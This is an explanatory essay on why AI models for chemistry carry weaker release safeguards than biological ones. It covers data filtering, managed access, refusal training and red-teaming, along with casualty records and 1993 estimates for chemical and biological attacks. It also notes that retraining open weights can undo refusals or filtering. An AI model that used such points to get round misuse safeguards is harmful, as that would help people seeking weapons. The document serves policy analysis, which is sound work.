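# Why chemistry has weaker AI release norms than biology

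## Background: AI models in chemistry and biology, and what a release norm is

Chemists and biologists both use AI models to predict how molecules behave and to design new ones, and in both fields a small part of that ability could help someone make a weapon. Developers of biology models have begun to filter dangerous material out of the training data, check who is asking for access, and test for misuse before release. Developers of chemistry models rarely do any of this, and tend to put the code and the trained model online with the paper.

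The difference in attitude appears in checklists and appendices. *RETRO SYNFLOW* (2025) introduces a model that plans how to make a given molecule. Its conference checklist includes a question about safeguards for models with a high risk of misuse, and the one-line answer is that a paper about this kind of planning "does not pose such risks". *Assay2Mol* (2025), which describes a tool for proposing drug candidates, is more cautious. It says in an appendix that the tool, like a broad class of molecule generators, could be misused. These two papers can't show how common either position is.

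### What the models do

A chemical AI tool is a specialised model that predicts the properties of molecules, proposes new molecules or plans how to make them.

Property prediction models estimate a molecule's solubility, boiling point or toxicity from its structure. Developers train them on molecules whose properties have already been measured, so that they can make estimates for molecules that haven't been. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a study of these tools that a group of scientists carried out in 2025 for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty banning such weapons. It cites a toxicity model that averaged 87% balanced accuracy (the mean of its success rates on toxic and on harmless substances) over nine toxicity tests. The animal tests themselves were only about 81% reproducible. Drug companies want these estimates early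 so that they can drop harmful candidates before spending money on them.

Molecular design works in reverse, with the user naming the desired properties and the model suggesting structures. Synthesis planning then works out how to make the molecule. Many planning tools use retrosynthesis, starting from the target and stepping backwards through its precursors, the simpler chemicals from which a chemist could make it. The number of possible paths makes this difficult. Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2025), in *General purpose models for the chemical sciences*, give an example in which one type of reaction and a few hundred building blocks already produce tens of thousands of possibilities. With five types of reaction, the estimate is around 10²², far too many to check one by one. Experienced chemists narrow the options using judgement that is hard to put into words, while the software uses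 patterns learned from databases of past reactions.

A biological AI tool is a specialised model that predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other biological sequences. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Evo 2, which was trained on genomes, predicts the effects of genetic changes and can support design at the scale of a whole genome. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of large AI companies, lists Evo 2 among recent advances. Carter and Butchello (2026) point out in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that many biological tools add little to the risk of misuse. They are concerned about tools like those that predict for vaccine developers how deadly a new virus is or how readily it spreads, because the same predictions could help someone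 who wanted to make a worse virus.

The border between chemistry and biology tools is fuzzy. Proteins are molecules too, and the 2024 Nobel Prize for protein structure prediction was in chemistry. In practice, people mostly classify a tool by its training data and the community that built it.

General-purpose AI models, such as chatbots and agents, can answer questions in many fields, including chemistry and biology. Chemists have a particular reason to want them, because chemical data come in many small, irregular datasets. In one large collection that Alampara and colleagues describe, the biggest dataset is about three million times the size of the smallest. Specialised models handle such data poorly, but a language model can often process it as text.

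An agent is a general-purpose model that can plan, remember and use other software. It can pick a specialised tool, prepare the input and interpret the output for a user who could not have run the tool alone. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes developers adding chat interfaces to both chemical and biological design software, and says there is little research on how much more accessible this makes the tools. With such an interface, a tool released for a few hundred specialists may later reach people its developers did not expect to use it.

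Automated laboratories turn instructions from a computer into physical experiments. In a cloud laboratory, the user sends instructions over the internet and the provider's robots carry them out. The OPCW's group cites a RAND paper that identified 15 organisations offering this service. In a self-driving laboratory, the software also chooses the next experiment based on the last result. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) argues for separating capability from permission in such laboratories, so that a language model may propose a reaction but does not have unrestricted authority to run it.

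### Dual use, uplift and two umbrella labels

Dual use means that the same knowledge or tool can serve a peaceful purpose or a harmful one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the example of a system that gets better at chemical synthesis, and so gets better at making both medicines and poisons. Much of the discussion in chemistry goes back to one demonstration of dual use, the 2022 experiment with a drug-discovery model called MegaSyn. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* concludes that governance should follow risk and not merely the scientific field. On that principle, governing chemistry and biology differently is acceptable only if their risks differ.

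Nearly all useful chemistry is dual use to some degree, so the term alone isn't enough to decide what to restrict. A more helpful concept is uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the other resources available. For example, a model that recites a textbook gives almost no uplift to somebody who owns the textbook. EBRC (2024), a consortium of engineering biologists, urged the US government to measure something similar, how much a model helps with a task compared with doing it without the model.

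Measuring uplift directly would mean asking people to work on weapons, which national laws and treaties may forbid. Researchers therefore often use harmless stand-in tasks, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria. Others use written questions. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports on a test by the company Scale AI with 600 chemistry questions, each of which could come from an honest researcher or a malicious one. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% unaided and about 48% with a language model's help, an uplift of about 16 percentage points. Written questions can't show how much of that uplift would carry over to a laboratory.

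Policy documents often group chemistry and biology under one label, either "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) or the narrower "chem-bio", but they don't always treat the two equally. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute asked for advice on "Chemical and/or Biological AI Models". The Center for Health Security (2024) replied that the institute should put pandemic-level risks first, and EBRC's reply discussed testing "chem-bio models for biosecurity risks". Both bodies work mainly on biology, so this focus is unsurprising. But a developer's CBRN policy can also be almost entirely about pathogens, so it is worth checking how much of the policy covers chemistry.

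### The two treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans the development, production, use, stockpiling and transfer of chemical weapons, according to Xinhua's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026). The CWC's Schedules list chemicals that member states must declare and that OPCW inspectors can check.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has been in force since 1975 and bans biological and toxin weapons. It has no inspection body.

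Neither treaty text mentions AI models. The OPCW's group says that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, although it wants to take part in the discussion.

### What a release norm is

A release norm is a shared expectation about what a developer does before making a model, its code or its training data available. AI research has a strong norm of openness. Shevlane calls open sharing "routine and expected" in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work. Because openness is the default, a developer who restricts sharing usually has to give a reason.

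The effect of a release depends heavily on which components it includes. Carter and Butchello distinguish code, training data and weights. The code contains the architecture and algorithms. It may be enough for a reviewer to judge a paper, but it does nothing without training. A competent person who also has the training data can rebuild the model if they can pay for the computing. The weights are the trained parameters, and together with the code they provide the model's full capability immediately. A model whose weights are released is called open-weight. Anyone can run or alter it, and the developer cannot recall it. A restrictive licence then offers little protection. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

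Norms of restraint take several forms, and developers often combine them.

- *Withholding the weights.* The developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people send it queries. EvolutionaryScale does this with its protein model ESM3, while openly offering a smaller version for academic research. A milder variant is staged release, which OpenAI tried in 2019 with the language model GPT-2, publishing smaller versions before the full one.
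- *Filtering the training data.* The developer leaves out material that would teach the model something dangerous, such as data on pathogens. The Frontier Model Forum warns that later training by somebody else may partly restore what the filter took out.
- *Managed access.* Only users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked get the model or dataset. AlphaFold 3 has a light form of this: anyone can use a hosted version, but only people who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights.
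- *Testing before release.* The developer, or an outsider, measures what the model could contribute to a harmful task and decides on the terms of release afterwards.
- *Holding back details in a paper.* Microsoft did something close to this after a study in *Science* of weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders. The paper came out, but some of the data and tools behind it sit under tiered access.

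None of these is unique to biology. The OPCW's group lists identity checks, screening filters and pre-release testing among the measures vendors of chemical tools could adopt.

A safeguard is any measure that limits misuse of a model, and the norm is the expectation that a developer will have one. General-purpose models have safeguards that specialised tools mostly lack. A chatbot can refuse a request, and its developer can monitor inputs and outputs. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) includes both measures. A biological model cannot refuse because it has no way to assess its user's intent, so *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) puts most of the burden on controls outside the model. The same reasoning seems to apply to chemistry, where a property predictor takes in a structure and returns a number regardless of who is using it.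 The safety of such tools depends largely on the release decision.

A norm differs from a company policy and from a law. Under its own Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter protections because its tests could not rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level of ability. That policy binds Anthropic, which can rewrite it. It becomes a norm when outsiders start to expect the same of every developer, so that a reviewer, funder or colleague asks a developer who skipped the tests why they did so. A law is a rule that a state can enforce. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. They describe most such efforts as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to write parts of them into law.

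Norms can also develop without either of the other two. Biosecurity and cybersecurity researchers worked out their own procedures for publishing risky findings, and Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) presented these as examples for the AI field, which had had less time to develop any.

### Explaining the gap and justifying it

Suppose a town has a lifeguard at its swimming pool but none at its river beach. One resident says that the pool's insurer demanded a lifeguard and the beach never had an insurer. That is an explanation of how the difference arose, and it leaves open whether people drown at the beach. Another resident says that the river is knee-deep. If true, that is a justification for leaving things as they are, even if nobody had measured the river when the town hired its lifeguard.

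The insurer's demand may fully explain how the difference arose without justifying the decision to leave the beach unguarded. The river's shallowness may be an excellent reason for that decision even if it played no part in it. If the council measured the river first and decided on that basis, the shallowness both explains and justifies the decision. People who defend the gap between chemistry and biology sometimes offer an explanation as though it were a justification, or the reverse, so each of the four usual accounts should be assessed separately as an explanation and as a justification.

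1. Chemical attacks kill fewer people than a pandemic could, so chemical models call for less caution.
2. Chemistry already has a treaty with inspections, along with controls on materials, and these guard the step that matters most, which is getting hold of the chemicals.
3. Chemistry has no counterpart to DNA synthesis screening, in which companies check orders for synthetic DNA, and the people who place them, before making it, so limits on chemical models would have no similar checkpoint to support.
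4. Few people work on AI and chemical security, so nobody wrote the norms or pressed developers to follow them.

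## How large the gap is

Biology has some meaningful release norms, as all four accounts assume. Nearly two hundred scientists have signed a pledge, and the developers of a few famous models take real precautions. But most biological tools are released with no documented safeguard. The widest gap in the figures is between general-purpose models, nearly all of which have safeguards, and specialised tools, nearly all of which have none.

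### The protein-design pledge

In October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design, a research centre at the University of Washington, held a summit on AI safety. The institute's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* lists computational biologists, ethicists, science publishers and the White House science office among the guests. *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments* (2024), published five months later, sets out ten voluntary commitments for scientists who build AI for protein design.

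More than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries signed at the start, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*, and by April 2025 the list had 186 names. The signatories include David Baker and Frances Arnold, who both hold Nobel Prizes in chemistry, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. They signed as individuals, not on behalf of their employers.

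The fifth commitment deals directly with release. Signatories promise to keep evaluating their software and to look for and reduce every meaningful risk. The suggested methods are testing a system before release, fixing any problems found, and limiting the release if a serious problem can't be fixed. Most of the other commitments concern conduct around the software. Signatories also promise to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their orders, to help improve that screening, and to report people who seem to want to use protein design for harm.

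Openness remains the default under the pledge, and the signatories add that nobody should overstate a risk as an excuse for limiting open science. Each signatory decides which risks are meaningful and how best to carry out the commitments, with no inspector and no penalty for breaking them. A signatory who runs sensible tests, sees nothing alarming and posts the model's weights has kept the pledge.

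A year later, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), two of whom had signed the pledge, noted in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that no third party had yet published a biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. The effort did continue after the signing. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* reports on a January 2025 meeting that recommended actions to build on the commitments.

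The pledge is weak, but a reviewer or funder can cite it when a protein designer has skipped the tests. Chemists' codes of ethics cover professional conduct in general and offer little guidance on releasing a model.

### What the careful biology developers do

Evo 2's developers left the sequences of certain viruses out of its training data so that the model would be bad at designing such viruses. EvolutionaryScale did much the same for the open version of ESM3.

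With AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs focused more on consultation. According to the *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, they brought in experts to assess the risks, evaluated the model for dual use, consulted the research community and published a statement acknowledging the risk. Users of the hosted version have to log in. Google DeepMind is stricter with AlphaProteo, another of its protein tools, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as available only to selected researchers.

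AlphaFold 3 is also partly a chemistry tool. It can predict how a drug-like molecule binds to a protein, and the repository lists it under both small-molecule design and protein design. Its developers still treated it as a biosecurity matter. If a group with no ties to biosecurity had built a model with similar chemical uses, it might not have done the same.

Developers also need to know what to test a model for. Pannu and colleagues suggest starting from the kinds of laboratory research that biologists already treat as dangerous, and asking whether an AI model could do the same work or make it much easier. They argue against building the tests around lists of named pathogens. Such lists are clear and easy to follow, but they quickly become outdated, and biotechnologists increasingly use parts of one organism to give new traits to another.

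Pannu and colleagues think the first priority should be any capability that could help someone create a transmissible agent able to start a pandemic, or a similar outbreak among animals or plants. Their examples also include the design of more toxic molecules, which is as much a chemical capability as a biological one and which researchers had explored only on computers. They treat this as less urgent than pandemic risks because toxins, like non-transmissible pathogens, do not spread on their own, however dangerous they are.

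### Counting the safeguards in biological tools

The usual figure for biological tools with any safeguard is about 3%. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of AI models, covers more than 360 models, prioritising recent ones at the frontier of capability, scale or scientific impact. Fewer than 3% had any safeguard, whether filtered data, a risk evaluation, refusals or access controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar figure, 3% of 375 tools.

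Epoch AI has since repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which covers 1,196 models, nearly all released since September 2024. The team searched two academic databases and ChemRxiv, a server for chemistry preprints, and got about 34,000 results. Language models then filtered out irrelevant papers and extracted details from the rest. People checked the 72 most notable models and every model that appeared to have a safeguard.

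This procedure catches false positives better than omissions. If the language model overlooked a safeguard described in a paper, or the developer described it only on a website, the developer's model would probably have been recorded as having none. Epoch AI also counted only concrete measures, such as removing hazardous data or having experts try to misuse the model. Admitting that a model could do harm did not count, nor did stating that its benefits outweighed its risks.

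By this measure, 3.2% of the models have a safeguard. More than half of the models with safeguards are frontier language models such as GPT-5.2, which Epoch AI included because people use them for biology. Without them, the share drops to 1.4%, or about 17 models. Around eleven of the 17 use safety techniques applied after training, such as teaching the model to refuse, and around six were trained on filtered data. A few missed papers would change these numbers noticeably, but safeguards would still be rare.

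Testing is about as rare. Only 3% of all the models have a documented risk assessment or a test for dangerous abilities, and most of these are again frontier language models. Biology researchers share their models fairly freely despite the field's reputation for caution. Of all the models, 58% have public code for running them, 46% have public training data and 23% have public weights.

Many of the models behind the 1.4% are chemical AI tools, so the figure is not a score for biology alone that can be compared with a separate one for chemistry. Epoch AI defines biology broadly enough to include a good deal of chemistry. Its small biomolecule design category covers models that generate drug-like molecules, predict their properties for design purposes or plan their synthesis. Together with protein engineering, this category makes up nearly half of the database.

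Epoch AI leaves the details of the safeguards out of its public database and shares them on request, so outsiders can't simply split the figure by field, but they can calculate the largest possible gap. If all 17 safeguarded models were biological in the narrow sense, and small-molecule tools made up half the database (they make up less), just under 3% of biological tools would have safeguards and no chemistry tools would. On this count, the gap between specialised tools in the two fields is at most about three percentage points.

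A percentage like this gives every model equal weight, although some are more worrying than others. Carter and Butchello point out that many biological tools add little to the risk of misuse, and a harmless model doesn't need safeguards. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* makes a related objection to catalogues in general, which record a model's size, openness and declared safeguards, but not necessarily what it enables someone to do. Villalobos and Atanasov also found that the most capable models, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tend to have more safeguards than others. If biology's norm holds mainly for the models that matter most, the low average would be weaker evidence against it.

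### Are the dangerous tools the restricted ones?

The best evidence on this comes from the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which RAND Europe, a policy research institute, produced with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Zakaria (2026) describes the method in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. The team defined eight categories of tool, found 1,131 tools and narrowed them to 57 for close study. (The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives the starting number as 1,107.) The team then scored each of the 57 on the abilities that could help with misuse and on how mature and available it is, and combined the scores.

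RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools red, meaning high concern. Several of these have capabilities such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Another 15 tools were rated amber, to be followed up case by case, and the other 29 needed no immediate action. Eight of the 13 red tools (61.5%) were fully open source, and about 47 of the 57 tools had at least one open-source component.

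The 57 tools are leading ones, so the results don't show that 23% of all biological tools are highly dangerous. Availability also counts towards the score, so an open tool will tend to rank above a closed one with the same abilities, and some of the openness in the red group comes from the scoring method. Outsiders can't check individual ratings because, as Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, the index doesn't disclose which tools it assessed.

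Still, eight tools that a biosecurity team put at the top of its list were freely available. A working norm of restraint should have restricted these first. AlphaProteo fits the view that biology restricts its dangerous models and shares the harmless ones, but the red group does not.

The index also covers small biomolecule design, so it overlaps slightly with chemistry, as Epoch AI's count does. RAND is now building a successor that will track new tools continuously. It will include a calculator that developers of biological tools can use to rate their own models and find suitable voluntary safeguards.

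### Specialised tools in chemistry

For chemistry the evidence consists of individual papers and releases. It gives an idea of common attitudes but can't support a percentage.

*RETRO SYNFLOW* gives a one-line reply to the checklist question about safeguards, and other papers give similar replies. *The Importance of Being Scalable* (2024) says the question isn't relevant. *Compact SO(3) Equivariant Atomistic Foundation Models via Structural Pruning* (2026) says that models for simulating materials carry no high risk of misuse and need nothing beyond ordinary open-source practice. *MCSA* (2026) gives much the same answer, on the grounds that the research belongs to physics and materials science.

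These three papers are about models that calculate the forces between atoms so that researchers can simulate how a material or molecule behaves. The answer is probably right for most such work. It is harder to accept without an argument in *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026), which deals with AI agents that use chemical software, but that paper's justification is a single sentence that only denies the risk.

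The checklist makes it easy to claim that a model is harmless. Its examples of risky releases are language models, image generators and datasets scraped from the internet, so a chemist who has trained a model on molecules may not recognise their work in any of them. The form also doesn't require evidence for the claim. A handful of papers can't show how often chemists make it, and biologists fill in the same kind of form.

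Well-known chemistry tools are also released openly. AstraZeneca publishes REINVENT 4, which generates molecules, and AiZynthFinder, which plans syntheses, along with trained models for both. Chemprop, a property predictor that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is open too. All three have licences that let anyone use, change and redistribute the software, and there is no check on who downloads it. *MolRGen* (Formont, Darrin and colleagues, 2026) likewise comes with public code and data for a system that trains language models to propose drug candidates. Companies keep many industrial models private, but they do so for commercial reasons and would whatever the norm.

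### Two chemistry developers who held back

ether0 is a language model for chemistry that FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, released in June 2025. A user describes the desired molecule in English and the model answers with a structure. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, trained it on about 640,000 problems drawn from laboratory results. It then did better at designing molecules than the leading general-purpose models of the time, and better than four human experts working without reference sources.

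FutureHouse took some precautions first. According to its model card, *ether0* was trained to refuse requests for compounds on Schedules 1 and 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and requests on familiar malicious topics such as explosives and poisons. Narayanan, Braza and colleagues (2025) report that they also red-teamed the model, trying to draw harmful answers out of it. Both steps count as safeguards under Epoch AI's definitions, which makes ether0 better safeguarded than nearly every specialised tool in biology.

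The developers also argued that the remaining risk was small because the structures of toxic compounds are generally known already and the model helps no more than a web search with practical work such as purifying a product or making it in quantity. Critics may disagree with this reasoning, but they can check it, whereas the one-line checklist answers give them nothing to check.

The refusal training is a limited safeguard. FutureHouse released the weights under a permissive licence, so other people can retrain the model, and FutureHouse can't monitor their use of it the way it monitors the agents on its own platform. The Schedules are also the kind of list that Pannu and colleagues advise against for pathogens, and a list of known compounds is poorly suited to a model whose purpose is to propose new ones.

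Coscientist, a 2023 system that used GPT-4 to plan chemical experiments and carry them out with laboratory equipment, had a more restrictive release. Its developers, Boiko and colleagues, cited safety concerns and said they would release the full code, data and prompts only once the United States had regulations for AI and its scientific uses. In the meantime they offered a simpler version so that others could see how the approach worked. Pannu and colleagues quote the Coscientist team's safety supplement, which calls for guardrails against the dual use of language models.

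Tying the release to regulation meant a long wait. An October 2023 executive order directed federal agencies to work on evaluating dangerous AI capabilities, including chemical ones, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025.

The people behind these two exceptions also have ties to biology. Andrew White, who co-led the technical work on ether0, signed the protein-design pledge. Robert MacKnight and Gabe Gomes, chemical engineers who co-authored Coscientist, later wrote, with Pannu, the paper on biological capabilities of concern. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that chemistry developers are more likely to be cautious after spending time with people who work on biosecurity, and that chemists don't yet expect this caution of one another.

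### General-purpose models

Safeguards are normal among general-purpose models, and Epoch AI found them in 95% of the frontier language models it counted. Nearly all of these models have filters that check requests or answers while the model is in use, and 62% have some restriction on access. By early 2026, developers routinely tested new models for dangerous biological abilities before releasing them. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, says that the big AI companies have at least begun to address misuse, unlike many developers of biological models.

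The companies mostly treat chemistry and biology alike in their written thresholds, which are the levels of AI ability at which they promise stronger protections. The 2025 wording from the three largest developers is below.

- *Anthropic* set its threshold at a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them.
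- *OpenAI* had a single category called "Biological and Chemical". A model reached the "High" level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats.
- *Google DeepMind* asked whether a model could give people with modest resources enough help with CBRN weapons to cause severe harm. Its first framework, in 2024, had covered only biosecurity, and it widened the heading the following year.

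Read literally, any of these thresholds could be crossed by a model that was good at chemistry and hopeless at biology.

In 2025 all three companies released models with stronger safeguards against biological risks because they couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May, and at first focused its new protections on biological weapons because it believed these weapons accounted for most of the danger. OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent. It treated the system as "High" in the joint biological and chemical category, but the doubt it described was whether a novice could use the system to cause severe biological harm.

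So chemistry came under the heavier protections largely because it was grouped with biology. The October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* calls the companies' approach precautionary because they acted on incomplete evidence about real-world risk. They took that precaution for biology first.

OpenAI's data filtering shows the same tilt toward biology. When the company released an open-weight model in 2025, it filtered the training data with a tool built for all CBRN subjects, but said the filtering was "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", as quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Outsiders can't easily tell how much chemistry the filter removed, and a researcher whom Fortune interviewed complained that OpenAI and Anthropic reveal very little about this stage of training.

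The Frontier Model Forum drew on biosafety and biosecurity experts to write its taxonomy of safeguards against biological misuse. Many of the measures would carry over to chemistry with little change, but chemists would still have to decide which chemical questions a filter should block.

Major chatbots also restrict help with chemical weapons. A filter or refusal policy for CBRN subjects covers chemical ones too, whereas a typical open chemistry tool has no such safeguards. The difference is that biological risks prompted the companies' stronger measures and received most of their effort. Whether tests of the models support that choice is a separate question.

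### Norms by field

Among specialised tools, release norms are weak in biology and weaker in chemistry. Biology has a pledge, a few prominent developers who filter data or limit access, and organisations that keep count, while chemistry has only some careful individuals. Going by the ceiling worked out above, if chemical tools matched biological ones, at least 97 in 100 would still be released without a documented safeguard. The practices of biology's most careful developers are therefore a better target for chemistry than biology's average.

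| | Biological AI tools | Chemical AI tools | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared promises about release | Protein-design pledge with 186 signatories, voluntary | The same pledge, but only where a tool designs proteins | Each company's own framework, with biology and chemistry usually under one heading |
| Documented safeguards | 1.4% of specialised models in Epoch AI's count | Small-molecule tools are part of the same 1.4% | 95% of frontier language models |
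| Training data | Evo 2 and the open ESM3 leave out some pathogen sequences | ether0 relies on refusals added after training | OpenAI has used a CBRN filter, with an emphasis on biology |
| Tests before release | Rare; AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2 are exceptions | ether0's developers red-teamed it | Standard for biological abilities |
| Access | Often open, including eight of the 13 tools rated most worrying | Open for ether0, REINVENT 4, AiZynthFinder and Chemprop; Coscientist's full code held back | Mostly through the company's own servers, with filters |

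## The view that chemical attacks are too limited in scale to need the same rules

Defenders of chemistry's looser norms often start with the number of people an attack could kill. A poison can't reproduce, so an attacker who wants to harm ten times as many people generally has to make and release about ten times as much. Each extra batch takes money and time and gives the police another chance to notice. A contagious pathogen needs no such effort after the first few infections, because infected people produce more of it and pass it on.

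People who hold this view also argue that release norms slow research and shut out some honest users, so a field should accept them only where a misused model could contribute to a catastrophe. A biology model might help someone start a pandemic that could reach every country, while a chemistry model might help with an attack on a train, a building or perhaps a town. Such an attack would be terrible for the people there, but it would end when the chemical ran out, and hospitals elsewhere would still be working. They conclude that biologists should hold back their most dangerous models but chemists can keep sharing theirs.

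### How contagion multiplies harm

If ten people catch a new disease and each infected person infects two others, the number of new infections doubles with every generation of spread. It reaches 10,240 after ten generations and 10,485,760 (10 × 2²⁰) after twenty. If each generation took five days, twenty generations would take a hundred days.

This assumes that nothing slows the disease down. But some people are already immune, and survivors usually become immune for a while. People stay at home, governments close schools, and doctors find treatments and vaccines. Even a modest slowdown has a large effect because it compounds with each generation. If each patient infects 1.5 people on average instead of two, the twentieth generation has about 33,000 new infections, some 300 times fewer. If each patient infects fewer than one on average, the outbreak dies out. The ten million are infections,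 not deaths, and a disease that killed one patient in a hundred would kill about 100,000.

Contagion therefore makes enormous death tolls possible without making them likely. Chemical weapons have no similar mechanism, as the first big gas attack of the First World War illustrates. German forces released around 160 metric tons of chlorine near the Belgian town of Ypres in April 1915, according to *The evolution of chemical weapon use since 1990*, a brief from the European Union's security research institute (EUISS). The historian Simon Jones thinks the attack may have killed between 800 and 1,400 people, though he adds in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* that nobody can calculate the number. By his estimate, the attack used more than 100 kilograms of chlorine for every death.

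### Chemical attacks and pandemics on record

Casualty figures for chemical attacks are unreliable, as those for Ypres show. Jones calls the Allies' figure of 5,000 dead a gross exaggeration for propaganda, but RFE/RL's *Chemical Weapons* gives more than 6,000. A table from Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British campaign group, gives 350.

Totals for the whole war agree better. Scientists for Global Responsibility put gas deaths at about 88,500. *Chemical Weapons*, from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), gives nearly 100,000, and United Nations background material on the Chemical Weapons Convention gives more than 100,000. The agreement may be partly luck, since Faith (2016), in *Gas Warfare*, calls the casualty data "inherently inaccurate" and finds dependable records for only four countries.

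The table sets these deaths beside later attacks, one industrial accident and two pandemics.

| Event | What happened | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| First World War, 1914–1918 | Armies on both sides used gas | 88,500 to more than 100,000 |
| Bhopal, India, 1984 | A pesticide plant leaked toxic gas | About 3,800 to more than 20,000 |
| Halabja, Iraq, 1988 | Iraqi forces attacked a Kurdish town | About 3,200 to 5,000 |
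| Matsumoto, Japan, 1994 | A cult released sarin, a nerve agent | 8 |
| Tokyo, 1995 | The same cult released sarin on the subway | 13 or 14 |
| Ghouta, Syria, 2013 | Rockets carried sarin into suburbs of Damascus | 281 to 1,429 |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | Pandemic | 17 million to 100 million |
| COVID-19, from 2019 | Pandemic | About 7 million reported, 15 million or more estimated |

The wide ranges mostly come from different ways of counting. For Bhopal, the low figure is the state government's official count, and the high one includes people who died of their injuries over the following decades. For Halabja, RFE/RL gives up to 5,000 dead, most of them civilians, and the lower figure comes from a list of named victims. For Ghouta, French intelligence could confirm at least 281 deaths, while the US government announced 1,429. The higher COVID-19 figure is the World Health Organization's estimate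 of excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal years) for 2020 and 2021 only.

Even on the lowest estimate, the 1918 influenza killed about 170 times as many people as gas did in the First World War. The chemical events that killed thousands of people involved an army or a large factory. Of the two attacks by a group without state backing, one killed 8 people and the other killed 13, or 14 counting a victim who died many years later. AI developers worry mainly about individuals and small groups, who have the most to gain from a model's help, so these two attacks are the closest match to their concern.

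Death counts alone understate the harm chemical weapons do. Scientists for Global Responsibility counts 1.24 million gas casualties in the First World War, of which only about 7% were fatal. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* puts the number injured in Tokyo at more than 5,500. EUISS instead separates the victims into over a thousand injured and several thousand with psychological problems such as post-traumatic stress.

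A bigger problem is that the table compares chemical attacks with pandemics that had no known attacker. The 1918 influenza was not an attack, there is no good evidence that anyone released COVID-19 on purpose, and nobody is known to have started any other pandemic deliberately. The table can show how bad a pandemic gets, but not how likely a deliberate one is.

### The 1993 comparison

A fairer test would compare what the same attacker could do with each type of weapon. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, published such a comparison in a 1993 study of weapons of mass destruction. It estimated how many people would die if a single aircraft released either sarin or anthrax spores over a city.

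They assumed a highly efficient release over unprotected people, at a density of 3,000 to 10,000 per square kilometre. The aircraft carried ten times as much sarin as anthrax by weight, because more anthrax would have been wasted on a city. Across three kinds of weather and the range of densities, they estimated that sarin would kill between 300 and 8,000 people and anthrax between 130,000 and 3 million. In each kind of weather, the anthrax estimate was at least 300 times the sarin estimate, and in one it was more than 1,000 times.

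The analysts called their assumptions "somewhat arbitrary" and warned that the effects of both weapons depend heavily on the weather and on how well people can protect themselves. The estimates also leave out the chance that an attack fails, which proved important in Japan soon afterwards.

These numbers count only people whom the original cloud reached, though they are sometimes cited in support of the scaling argument. Anthrax is infectious but not contagious, meaning that the bacteria multiply inside a person who inhales them but don't normally spread to others. According to the study, most of the biological agents that countries considered for warfare were also not contagious. An army has good reasons to avoid a contagious agent, which might spread too slowly to affect a battle and could infect its own side or its allies, but the analysts noted that a terrorist might not care about these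 problems.

The study also cites a much higher chemical estimate, which is that eight bombers, in ideal conditions for the attacker, could kill about 125,000 unprotected civilians in a densely populated city. That is more people than gas killed in the entire First World War. How many people a chemical attack could kill thus depends on the attacker. The number may be very high for a state with an air force, but such a state has its own chemists and would gain little from a published AI model.

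### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Matsumoto and Tokyo attacks, tried both chemical and biological weapons. It had around 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on its weapons programmes. The head of its biological work had studied virology at doctoral level.

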